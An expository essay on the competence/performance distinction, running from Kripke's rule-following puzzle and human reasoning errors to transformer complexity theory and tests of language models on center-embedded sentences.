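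The defender cannot stipulate that the extra brain matter leaves her ability to add intact without assuming what he set out to show, since extra brain matter that left an ability to quadd intact would lead her to answer 5. Errors raise the same difficulty. A child who never carries is making an error if she is adding, but not if she is following a rule without carrying, so we have to decide which rule she has before we can call her answer an error.

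The main reply comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, and *How (not) to think about idealisation and ceteris paribus-laws* (Kowalenko, 2008) develops it. Physicists accept some laws that are stated for perfectly elastic molecules, even though such molecules could exist only in a world without electrical forces and nobody knows what that world would be like. Fodor argued that we can likewise accept that a person with unlimited memory could add any two numbers, even if we don't know what else would be true of her.

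Martin Kusch answered in 2005 that physicists can justify their idealization because they can bring real gases close to the ideal conditions. They can also add the neglected forces to the equation to improve their predictions, as van der Waals did. Nobody can do the same for sums of numbers far larger than the number of atoms in the universe.

Kowalenko thinks this demands too much, because some idealizations isolate one cause and don't approximate what happens. He borrows an example in which a hundred forces act on a particle along one line. The first ninety-nine are equally strong and alternate in direction, and the last is twice as strong. If a scientist discovers them one by one, each new force makes her description more realistic, but her total switches between one unit and zero instead of steadily approaching the truth.

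Kowalenko also has evidence from psychology. Children take longer than adults over simple sums, but Rivera and colleagues found no relation between age and accuracy. Kowalenko concludes that children understand arithmetic as well as adults but have less efficient working memory. If he is right, memory can improve while the ability to add stays the same, as Fodor's idealization assumes.

Kowalenko's reply shows that a scientist may idealize away a memory limit once she has reason to think that someone adds, but it doesn't give her that reason. Growing up changes a person's memory modestly, and equal accuracy on easy sums is weak evidence of equal understanding. Kowalenko also concedes that no study has directly checked whether people asked to add are in fact adding, because researchers assume that they are.

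A weaker answer is enough for someone who only wants to predict behavior. Any particular version of quus departs from addition at a definite number, and a tester can ask about numbers beyond it. A finite series of tests cannot exclude every version, but it cannot establish any other general law with certainty either. The tester can also examine the person's written working. Someone who adds column by column treats a pair of digits the same way wherever it occurs, so to quadd she would need an extra step that checks the size of the whole number. A determined skeptic can raise Kripke's question again about each column, so the absence of that step makes quus implausible but does not refute it.

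### Whether people reason badly or only perform badly

Psychologists had meanwhile collected many cases in which educated people fail at logic and probability. In a famous task devised by Peter Wason, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that every card with an A has a 3 on its other side. Few people correctly choose A and 7, the only cards that could break the rule by pairing an A with a number other than 3.

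*Reason and Rationality* describes a widely discussed interpretation of such results, on which ordinary people lack the competence for many reasoning tasks and fall back on simple rules of thumb. Cohen (1981), in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, argued that experiments cannot show people to be irrational. Roughly, he argued that our only standard of good reasoning is the intuitions of ordinary people, once they have made those intuitions consistent with each other. A theory of people's reasoning competence rests on the same intuitions, so the competence must agree with the standard. An answer marked wrong therefore shows that something interfered with the person's reasoning or that the experimenter applied the wrong standard.

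Christiansen treated immunity to evidence as a defect in a theory, but in Cohen's argument that immunity follows from the nature of good reasoning. Daniel Kahneman, whose experiments were among Cohen's targets, complained that people who argue this way recognize only "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists".

Cohen's argument also conflates what a person would accept after reflection with the procedure she uses when she faces the cards, and the two may differ. Someone might see at once why the 7 card is right when a friend explains it, then get the next such problem wrong. She has good intuitions about logic but may have no method for finding the answer. Cohen could call this a failure of performance, but then "competence" no longer means a procedure that she has.

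In 2000, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West tried to make the excuses testable by working out what each one implies about differences between people. If errors are momentary lapses, someone who errs on one task should be no more likely than anyone else to err on another. If errors come from limited mental capacity, people with more capacity should make fewer. According to Hitchcock's (2000) summary of one of their earlier experiments, scores on four types of reasoning task correlated with each other in every pairing but one, so lapses can't account for all the mistakes.

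Stanovich and West measured capacity mostly by scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. Among about 180 students, SAT scores correlated at 0.39 with success on Wason's task and at 0.47 with success on syllogisms in which logic and common sense conflicted. In a second group of more than 500 students, SAT scores correlated at 0.55 with a combined score on seven tasks, which accounts for about 30% of the variation in that combined score. Students' overconfidence about their own knowledge had almost no relation to their SAT scores. Some students with below-average SAT scores correctly answered tasks that others got wrong, so the tasks don't require exceptional capacity.

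The correlations do not settle why people make errors. People who are always careless will make more slips on every task, which produces a correlation even if each slip is random. Stanovich and West would class such a lasting tendency as a limit, because they reserve the term "performance error" for temporary lapses. A more serious problem is that a student may do well on the SAT because she has a better memory or because she has learned more logic. Low scorers may therefore have the right procedure but too little capacity to use it, or they may lack the procedure, and the correlation would look the same either way.

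Later results haven't removed this ambiguity. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports correlations of about 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and several kinds of probabilistic and scientific reasoning. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) still treated whether rationality and intelligence are distinct as an open question.

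Cohen could have accepted all of these numbers, since he sometimes counted limited capacity as a performance factor. His position would be harder to defend if people kept making an error when they had ample time and understood both the problem and the relevant principle. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky came close to testing this in 1974, when they gave people arguments for and against a principle of decision theory that many people's choices violate. The participants found the case against the principle at least as convincing and mostly didn't change their choices to fit it. This suggests that they rejected the principle rather than made a slip, so Cohen was right that the experimenter's standard is sometimes the problem. But it also shows that experiments can help distinguish a disputed standard from a mistake.

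### What makes a competence claim testable

Suppose a researcher claims that someone has a general procedure and blames that person's failures on a resource limit. The researcher can test this by measuring the limit on another task, using the measurement to predict where errors will begin and how fast they will increase, and then relieving the limit to see whether results improve by the predicted amount.

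Measuring the limit separately answers the complaint that P can be anything. In the 1970s, Kimball, and later Frazier and Fodor, proposed that people take in a sentence through a moving window of about six words. Center-embedded sentences would then be hard because the main verb arrives after its subject has left the window. This proposal is specific enough to test, and it fails, because "Boys girls cats bite see fall" has only six words and is as hard as longer sentences of the same kind. Other researchers capped how many unfinished phrases their sentence-processing programs could store, and set the cap where people fail. Christiansen rightly called this ad hoc, because a cap chosen to match the failures can't explain them. Larkin and Burns did better with their lists, which tested how well people could pair items without any grammar.

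Testing a claim about competence requires a measurement that captures the resource limit and nothing else. SAT scores don't meet this requirement because they also reflect other things. Even with a perfect measurement of someone's memory, we couldn't tell whether she uses it to add or to "quadd", which means following a rule that matches addition only for numbers below some threshold.

Predicting errors in advance guards against excuses invented afterward. It can also distinguish a resource limit from a cutoff in the rules. If English grammar allowed only one embedding, all English speakers should fail at the same depth, whereas a memory limit should make people with poor memories fail at shallower depths than people with good ones. Such predictions can fail. For example, a prediction that the memory limit is the same in every language would have been contradicted when German readers noticed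 the missing verb.

Successful predictions of this kind still don't establish an unbounded rule. Christiansen and Chater's networks had no such rule built in, yet they showed graded, humanlike errors and generated the prediction about missing verbs. These predictions can support a claim about the limit, but the claim that there is a general procedure behind it depends much more on what happens when the limit is eased.

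The multiplication example gives a definite prediction about relief. Suppose the woman gets 999 of every 1,000 single-digit products right. With paper to hold the intermediate results, she should get all hundred products in a ten-digit multiplication right about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905), and her final answers should be correct nearly that often if she adds carefully. If only one answer in five is correct, limited memory can't be the reason, because she has the paper, and her errors in single products are too rare to explain it. That result would be strong evidence against the claim that she knows a general method. Success near the predicted rate would support the claim, especially if she succeeds from the first attempt, before she has had much time to work out a method.

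Because of Christiansen's random strings, the tester should also check that the same help does much less for material of equal length that follows no rule. The tester should use new problems throughout, so that nobody can improve by memorizing them.

Relieving resource limits also tests Cohen's position. If people still make an error when they have unlimited time and paper and fully understand the question, a defender has to dispute the standard for judging their answers, as Slovic and Tversky's participants did, or name another limit. Researchers can then measure and relieve that limit too.

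Kripke's argument still applies, because relieving resource limits extends the range of tested cases by only a finite amount. Someone who multiplies correctly up to ten digits might be following a rule that changes at fifteen. A careful tester will therefore state the range the claim covers and which rival explanations the results rule out. This is usually enough to support a prediction about eleven digits, since nothing in the woman's written working suggests that her method will change there.

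## Whether the distinction applies to language models

Researchers can test whether a failure comes from missing competence or limited resources far more easily in a language model than in a person, because they can freeze the model's weights and give it new problems while changing only the token budget. But a researcher who runs these tests assumes that a model can have competence. Chomsky introduced the idea to describe what speakers know, and many people doubt that a language model knows anything.

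Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, avoid the word "knowledge". They define performance as how well a system's behavior meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Even a pocket calculator can have competence in this sense. But the definition doesn't specify which conditions are ideal, so anyone who uses it has to name the limits they are setting aside, because otherwise any failure could be blamed on conditions that weren't ideal.

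### Fair comparisons between people and machines

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) argued for the distinction using studies of infants and animals, who often know more than they can show. Babies drop their toys as if they expected the toys to stay in the air. But they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that poor motor control had hidden what they knew. Allowing for such limits can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax.

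Firestone's machines were image-classifying networks, which sometimes make bizarre mistakes. A tiny change to a photograph of a cat can make a network label it a dog, although people see no difference. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks, so that only changes still present after the eye's blurring could affect the result. The changes that still caused the networks to mislabel the cat gave it doglike features, and people who saw the picture briefly also took it for a dog.

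Zhou and Firestone did the reverse and gave people a limit that the networks have. Networks had confidently given some patterns of visual noise labels such as "crossword puzzle". These networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels, which doesn't include descriptions like "black and white bars". When people had to choose from the same list, they picked the networks' labels more often than chance would predict. Beating chance is a weak test, but the result makes the networks' labels look less strange.

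In a third case, the test favored people because researchers had used people to select its images, which were small pieces of photographs. People recognize the object in such a piece until the piece shrinks below a certain size, and then their accuracy collapses. The accuracy of networks declined gradually on the same pieces, which seemed to show that they see differently from people. When Funke and colleagues selected pieces by testing a network instead, the network's accuracy collapsed just as abruptly.

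Firestone also described a failure that he concluded was probably due to a lack of ability. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all of them stayed at or near chance. On one version, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Blurred vision couldn't account for this, and people and networks had the same two labels to choose from. The task doesn't seem to be tailored to people either, since ducklings and pigeons manage similar ones. Firestone did mention that other researchers had found an inefficient way around the problem. His conclusion depends on whether he ruled out every other explanation, but it shows how the distinction can also count against a machine.

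Researchers may also be unfair in how they score people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for measuring animals or machines against an inflated idea of human competence, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* applies it to neural networks. A researcher does this if she excuses people's grammatical mistakes but expects a model to make none. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) identifies two consistent policies. If outside factors interfere with a model's grammar, researchers may discount some of its errors as they do for people. If people's competence is closer to their performance than linguists assume, researchers should count human errors too, in matched conditions.

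In 2022, for example, Lakretz and colleagues found that people outperformed language models at matching distant subjects and verbs in nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen. Like Craun and Freedle's written aids, the examples may have shown the models how the construction works as well as what the task was. Either way, the original comparison was not evidence that the models couldn't learn the construction.

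### What can hide a language model's ability

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply the distinction to models in only one direction. When a model succeeds, researchers ask whether it might have memorized the answer, but when it fails, they often assume it lacks the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf call this assumption "auxiliary oversight" because it overlooks auxiliary factors, which are causes of failure other than a lack of that ability.

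A test may require a skill beyond the one it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often identified the grammatical sentence more reliably than asking the models did. For models, as for many people, answering a question about grammar is a different skill from following grammar.

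It is not always so clear which skill is extra to the one being tested. Webb and colleagues found that models matched or surpassed people on letter puzzles, such as changing MNO the way ABC changes to ABE. Lewis and Mitchell repeated such puzzles with the alphabet in a scrambled order. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a scrambled alphabet requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool such as a program they can run.

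Millière and Rathkopf propose that a demand is auxiliary if the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role in the system's successes. This criterion is reasonable, but applying it requires knowing which parts those are. Otherwise, someone defending the model could call any missing skill auxiliary. A more practical test is to handle the counting for the model and see whether its performance on the analogies recovers.

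A model may also fail because it has too little computation available. Millière and Rathkopf include in this category models that answer without a chain of thought, reasoning models on a small token budget, and an experimental model by Geiping and colleagues that repeats some of its internal calculations before it produces a word. In one sample problem, someone wanted to put glow sticks in jars but "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The experimental model chose "jars" with few repetitions and "glow sticks" with more. Millière and Rathkopf regard the success with more repetitions as latent competence that the model could not express with few. One sentence with two possible answers is weak support for that, but Geiping and colleagues also found that the model scored higher on whole benchmarks when they allowed more repetitions with the same weights.

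Finally, one process in a model may interfere with another. Nanda and colleagues examined a small network as it learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. The network formed a general method for addition while answers it had memorized earlier still spoiled its results on new problems. Further training removed the memorized answers. This is unusually direct evidence of competence without matching performance, because the researchers found the method inside the network rather than inferring it from later success. However, the evidence comes from a tiny network with a single task.

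Millière and Rathkopf warn against a second habit, "mechanistic chauvinism", which is denying that a model has an ability because it doesn't work the way people do. A model that adds by a method no school teaches can still add, provided the method works for new numbers of any kind. A giant table of memorized sums would not qualify, because it couldn't handle a sum that isn't in the table. The definition of competence used here likewise doesn't require a particular procedure.

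*Deflating Deflationism* applies similar reasoning to a common argument against models. If a student does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests, the tutor will suspect that the student has memorized answers. Skeptics reason the same way when a model solves a problem but fails after a small change in wording. But models of the time may have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because their software cut the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so they never received the individual letters.

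If that explanation is right, the model should count correctly when someone types the letters with spaces between them. If it still miscounts, the problem is more likely to be counting itself, as Webb and colleagues believed it was in the letter puzzles. The paper treats the failure on the unspaced word as closer to poor eyesight, which the spaces would correct, than to poor reasoning.

### The argument that models have no such gap

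Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, reject the comparison, at least for language. They point out that people find nested sentences harder with each level, whereas "John ate apple the" is wrong but not hard to process. They argue that limited memory explains this difference. They see "no reason to think that more (or less) time and working memory" would change how current models handle nested sentences, and so no sign of a similar gap in models.

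Those who doubt that the distinction between competence and resource limits applies to language models have a point when a model only assigns probabilities to the words of a sentence. Such a model puts every word through the same number of layers, so it can't spend more computation on a hard one. Ziv and colleagues tested eight models of this kind, from small networks trained on child-directed speech to a version of Meta's LLaMA, and scored them by the probabilities they assigned.

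Christiansen and Chater's simple recurrent networks, like people, did worse as nesting got deeper. Those networks compress all their earlier input into an internal state of fixed size. Today's language models can access every earlier word in their context, so any similar difficulty they have may have a different cause.

The argument is much weaker for models that write a chain of thought. A model could work through a nested sentence by listing each subject and crossing off the most recent one at each verb. This takes tokens, so a model with a larger token budget could handle deeper sentences. Written working nearly eliminated GPT-5.4's errors in one of Jiang and Zhai's tests, but those questions were about the order of people in a line, so the result doesn't prove that working would help with center-embedding. A direct test would measure how accurately models identify who did what to whom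 in increasingly deep sentences, with and without written working.

Ziv and colleagues could reply that a chain of thought is like pencil and paper, while human readers show their characteristic difficulties without such aids. That seems right, so a model's gap between competence and performance need not explain the human one. The resemblance between the two gaps matters a great deal for Ziv and colleagues' main target, Steven Piantadosi's proposal that language models are themselves good theories of human language, but forecasts of what a model will do don't depend on it.

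Ziv and colleagues also object that models provide probabilities, and a likely sentence may be ungrammatical, as in "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". Researchers who credit a model with grammatical competence therefore need a way to separate what it treats as grammatical from what it treats as likely. Ziv and colleagues leave open the possibility that studies of models' inner workings will eventually find such a distinction.

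### What a model can compute without writing anything down

Mathematicians have worked out fairly precisely what a chain of thought adds. Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in layers. For each token, a layer takes a weighted average of information from the tokens so far, a step called attention, and then transforms the result. A longer text requires more parallel calculations in each layer, but the number of layers stays the same.

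Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, use circuits to describe calculations that are wide but shallow. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns some bits (zeros and ones) into a single output bit. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve under these conditions:

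- The depth stays constant as the input gets longer.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.
- The circuits may use threshold gates, which output 1 when at least a set number of their inputs are 1.

Circuits of this kind can do a surprising amount, including multiplying two long numbers and adding up a long list of them.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer that answers without intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC0. Roughly, each layer consists of sums, products, divisions and similar operations, each of which a threshold circuit of constant depth can compute. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the depth of the whole circuit is also constant.

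The proof assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have limited precision. For an input of n tokens, each number has a number of bits proportional to log n. This is fairly realistic. To give equal weight to a million tokens, a model has to represent one millionth, and log₂ 1,000,000 is about 20. Computers commonly store such numbers in 16 or 32 bits. The result would not hold with unlimited precision, because a single number could store an entire text.

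The limit is tighter if the number of bits stays constant as the input grows. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that such a transformer can solve only problems in AC0, which is TC0 without threshold gates. Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot determine whether an arbitrarily long row of bits contains an odd number of ones.

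### Following a long series of swaps

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with balls A to E under them in order. Somebody swaps the contents of two cups, then of another two, and so on. Where is ball A at the end?

| Swap | Order of the balls afterward | Position of A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E | 1 |
| Cups 1 and 2 | B A C D E | 2 |
| Cups 2 and 3 | B C A D E | 3 |
| Cups 1 and 4 | D C A B E | 3 |
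| Cups 3 and 5 | D C E B A | 5 |
| Cups 2 and 5 | D A E B C | 2 |
| Cups 1 and 2 | A D E B C | 1 |

Counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough, because the order matters. If the first two swaps had come in the opposite order, ball A would have been in position 2 after them instead of position 3. A light switch is easier, because the number of flips determines whether the light is on, and threshold gates can count.

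David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements is as hard as any problem in NC1. This class contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. If constant-depth threshold circuits could track five objects through a series of any length, NC1 would equal TC0, the class of problems that such circuits can solve. Rearrangements of four or fewer objects have a simpler algebraic structure, and these circuits can track them.

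Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but as of August 2026 nobody had proved it. The result that no transformer can solve the five-cup problem at every length without written steps is therefore conditional on their being different. Open questions in this field can no longer be relied on to stay open. Lance Fortnow reported in *Open No More* (October 2026) that OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems, many of them in theoretical computer science. The separation of TC0 from NC1 isn't among the three results that Fortnow singled out.

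Even if the classes differ, the theorem doesn't explain why a particular model fails on a particular series, because it applies to a fixed number of layers and ever longer series. A solver can merge each pair of neighboring swaps into a single rearrangement, then merge neighboring rearrangements, and so on, halving the number each time. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds of merging and a million take 20. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 126 layers, so it has enough layers for a thousand swaps if each round takes only a few. If a model fails at thirty swaps, it probably hasn't learned this method.

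### What written steps add

The problem becomes simple for a model that can write down where ball A is after each swap. A thousand swaps then take about a thousand short notes, and the last note is no harder to write than the first, because each requires only the previous position and the next swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal generalized this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024). They again allowed about log n bits of precision, and asked how the range of solvable problems grows with the number of tokens a transformer may write before answering.

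| Tokens written for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that a finite automaton can solve, including the cups |
| Up to some fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

The last two rows rest on a construction that imitates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote, the direction it moved and its new internal state, so a computation of a thousand steps takes a thousand tokens. The transformer finds the symbol at the current tape position by using attention to retrieve what the machine wrote when it was last there. The construction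 requires a small change to how a standard transformer rescales numbers between layers, and attention that divides its weight equally among the best-matching tokens.

Li and colleagues showed that a transformer of constant depth and constant precision can evaluate any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, one for the output of each gate. This covers a very wide range of problems, but the transformer has to store the circuit's wiring in the numbers that mark each token's position. A longer input needs a different circuit, so the theorem describes a series of transformers, one for each input length. That makes it a poor guide to competence, because a system that has to be rebuilt for every new length corresponds to Miller and Chomsky's device F*, however well each version works.

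In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the weights are the same for all lengths and only the precision grows. In *Constant Bit-Size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025), Qian Li and Yuyi Wang proved that the precision can stay fixed too. A transformer of fixed size and precision can simulate any Turing machine if its context window is long enough, and the window length it needs corresponds to the amount of memory the computation uses. This is close to a mathematical version of device F, which could solve larger problems as soon as it had more memory.

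A model can also take extra steps without writing tokens. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal studied transformers that repeat a block of layers, with the same weights, about log n times. These transformers can follow the cups through a series of any length without writing anything. Geiping and colleagues' experimental model works similarly, so a model that writes no chain of thought may still have taken extra steps.

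### What the proofs settle about a trained model

These theorems about written steps prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal specified their weights by hand, whereas companies get theirs by training a network on enormous amounts of text and problems. The theorems are therefore consistent with a model that loses track of the cups despite a generous token budget, and also with a model that never loses track.

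Li and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks of this kind, including combining rearrangements, and written steps greatly improved the accuracy of shallow ones. But the training examples spelled out the intermediate steps, so the networks learned a procedure they were shown rather than finding one themselves.

The limits on models that answer without writing out intermediate steps are more general, because they hold for all possible weights. No amount of training can make a transformer with a fixed number of layers and log n precision solve a problem outside TC0 at every input length. If a model fails at such a problem without written steps, a researcher shouldn't conclude that better training would have given it a method that works at every length, and should test it again with written steps allowed.

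The theorems also assume that every step is correct, but a model with the right method may still make a mistake somewhere in a thousand swaps. The proofs concern only whether the steps fit, so they don't help determine whether a wrong answer came from such a mistake or from a bad method.

A more basic mismatch is that the proofs concern inputs of unlimited length, while every real model, like the brain in Kornai's argument, is a finite automaton. Taken literally, this means that no real system has a procedure for all lengths, so the question of competence would have the same answer for every model and every person.

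The question becomes useful again once the claim specifies the resources. A researcher can say that a model, with its weights unchanged, solves problems of size n when it gets r(n) tokens, and fix r before the test. For the cups, r(n) might be n, with one token of working per swap. For the full list of moves in the Tower of Hanoi, r(n) must grow at least as fast as 2^n, because the number of moves does. Fixing r in advance also limits how much searching or relearning a defender of the claim can pass off as the use of an existing method.

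Such a claim implies specific limits. If each swap takes four tokens to state and one to work out, a model with an output limit of 128,000 tokens can follow at most about 128,000 swaps in one answer. The instructions and working together would take 640,000 tokens, which fits in a context window of a million tokens. To have an even chance of following all the swaps without a mistake, the model could average no more than about one slip per 185,000 steps. If it fails at 200 swaps, the token limits can't be the reason, and the researcher can look for frequent slips or a missing method.

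Adding resources to a trained model can change the model itself, which doesn't happen in the proofs. A model has learned from texts up to a certain length, and a developer who extends its window may have to train it further, which changes the weights. The new model's success is then weaker evidence about what the old one could do. Kripke's critics had a similar problem with their imaginary larger brain. For the cups, a developer can avoid this problem by having software give the model a thousand swaps at a time, along with the position of ball A at the end of the previous batch. A hundred batches then cover 100,000 swaps with the same weights, and no batch is longer than the texts the model was trained on. The software divides up the work, but the model still has to follow every swap.

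## Tests that enlarge a problem while its rule stays the same

A researcher can lengthen the cup problem, a nested sentence, or a line of people described one pair at a time indefinitely without changing what the solver needs to know. This suggests a simple test of competence, in which a program generates problems of any size under one rule and the researcher sees how large a problem a model can solve. Because the program makes new problems for every test, the model is unlikely to have memorized the answers.

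Accuracy at each size is hard to interpret by itself. A score may fall because of slips or a resource limit, and it may stay steady because the system uses a shortcut that works at every size. Researchers therefore add controls, which change something the rule ignores but a shortcut might rely on, such as the wording, the plausibility of a sentence, or the part of the problem the question is about.

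Problems of equal size can also differ in difficulty. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) describes logic problems in which the number of constraints stayed at 75 while their makeup varied. One such change raised the weakest model's performance by up to 20%.

### Nested sentences, with and without examples

*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on sentences like "The keys that the man holds are ...". The models almost always preferred the right form of the inner verb, "holds". The researchers then added three words to the inner clause ("the man near the cabinet holds") without nesting it any deeper. When "man" stood between two plural nouns, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets", the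 models preferred the wrong form more than half the time. This is worse than guessing, so something was misleading them, probably the plural nouns. In an earlier experiment in Italian, people had stayed above chance on similar sentences.

Lampinen closed this gap between people and models by adding examples to the prompt of a larger model, Chinchilla, according to *Language Models as Models of Language*. The examples probably mattered more than the model's size, because GPT-3, which is also much larger than GPT-2, had failed on the same condition without them. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data and found that people, even after their training, were near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure. Both people and models seem to have needed some experience with these sentences to do well.

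In *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*, Daniel Hardt (2025) increased the depth of embedding. In late 2024, he gave GPT-4 and three weaker models sentences with one to four embedded clauses, such as "The teacher the student the driver saw hit is happy", and asked "Who saw who?" The answer is that the driver saw the student. Each GPT-4 score below comes from 200 sentences.

| Verb in the question | Examples in the prompt | Two embedded clauses | Three | Four |
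|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innermost | 0 | 50.0% | 38.5% | 19.5% |
| Innermost | 5 | 100% | 90.0% | 84.5% |
| Next one out | 0 | 16.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Next one out | 5 | 90.5% | 98.0% | 41.0% |
| Next one out | 25 | 99.5% | 100% | 84.0% |
| Next one out, some nouns with adjectives | 15 | 95.0% | 100% | 63.5% |

Hardt saw that a solver can answer the question about the innermost verb at any depth, without grasping nesting, by taking the two nouns just to the verb's left. He therefore also asked about the next verb out ("Who hit who?"), which requires skipping a verb and a noun. A model might still learn to count back a fixed number of words, so in another test he added adjectives to some of the nouns. GPT-4 did worse on both tests, but with enough examples it remained accurate at three levels and well above zero at four.

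The controls don't rule out another shortcut. All the examples in a prompt had the same depth as the test sentence. If their questions were also about the same verb, as seems likely, then the answer for sentences with four embedded clauses always contained the fourth noun and then the third. GPT-4 could have copied that pattern without working out the nesting. A better test would use examples with two embedded clauses and then ask about a sentence with four.

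Hardt also asked GPT-4 to spot sentences with a missing verb, which many English readers accept. With five examples or none, it did no better than guessing. With ten, it correctly judged 83.5% of the sentences with two levels of embedding and 59.0% of those with four. He suggested that GPT-4 may have learned the general rule and may have milder limits than people, but called his evidence far from conclusive.

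These scores are out of date. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, tested newer models on sentences with two embedded clauses and included no such sentences in the prompt examples. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 both scored 98%, so those models didn't need examples of the construction in the prompt. People scored 32.3%, but they saw the words one at a time and had five seconds to answer, while the models had the whole sentence in their context. The questions were about the innermost clause, so Hardt's shortcut would have been enough to answer them.

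### The same nesting with an unlikely meaning

A reader can work out who did what in "The cat that the dog chased meowed" without using grammar, because dogs chase cats and cats meow. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) introduces CenterBench, a test of how much models depend on such knowledge. It has 9,720 questions about 360 sentences with one to six embedded clauses. Half of the sentences describe plausible events. In the other half, each noun gets a verb that suits a different noun, as in "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied". Both halves nest their clauses the same way, so a reader who used only syntax should do equally well on both.

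Madhusudan and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Stronger models have since overtaken all three. Without extended reasoning, their accuracy fell steadily from about 80% with one embedded clause to between 24% and 52% with six, without collapsing at any particular depth. Plausibility made little difference with one or two embedded clauses. From three onward, the models did better on the plausible sentences, and at six the average gap was more than nine percentage points.

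The gap was largest on the easiest questions, such as "What did the dog do?" and "Who startled the dog?" The table gives Claude's accuracy on those questions with extended reasoning off and on.

| Embedded clauses | Plausible, off | Implausible, off | Plausible, on | Implausible, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 81.8% | 99.5% | 93.4% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
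| 4 | 87.0% | 53.0% | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83.9% | 51.0% | 99.5% | 93.1% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

With reasoning off, Claude's scores on plausible sentences made it look much better at following deep nesting than it was. With reasoning on, it got 91.9% right on the deepest implausible sentences, where knowledge of the world was no help. This is close to what happened when the woman multiplying ten-digit numbers had pencil and paper, and it suggests that most of Claude's earlier failures on these questions came from a lack of written working.

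The other two models also improved on these questions at the greatest depth, though less completely. On the implausible sentences, Gemini went from 32.7% to 69.0% and DeepSeek from 20.1% to 68.8%. DeepSeek's reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, is a separately trained model, so its gain may come partly from the extra training.

Madhusudan and colleagues interpret the gap in performance between plausible and implausible sentences as a measure of when models abandon syntax. They argue that a model that really analyzed structure would do equally well on both. People don't meet that standard. The students in Larkin and Burns's experiment did better on doubly embedded sentences when the meaning hinted at which noun went with which verb, and nobody concludes that they lacked English grammar. A system may have the rule but run short of memory and guess from the meaning. The gap measures how much a model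 relies on meaning, but it doesn't show whether the model has the rule.

The two halves also differ in more than plausibility. Many of the implausible sentences use long verb phrases, such as "blared the siren at" and "read rights to", which add nouns that the model must distinguish. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Madhusudan and colleagues report a median gap of 26.8 points for Claude across all depths and question types, but the gaps in their detailed results average only about 8 points.

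Some of the questions are poor measures of nesting. Without reasoning, Claude answered only 44.5% of the hard questions correctly on plausible sentences with a single embedded clause, and depth can hardly explain errors on such shallow sentences. One of these questions asks for "the consequence of the dog's involvement", and the expected answer is "none" if the dog's action affects nobody else. Reasoning raised Claude's score on the hard questions at six levels of nesting from 18.0% to 58.8% for plausible sentences and from 15.6% to 60.8% for implausible ones. Unclear questions may account for some of the remaining errors, which Madhusudan and colleagues see as a sign of basic limits in processing structure.

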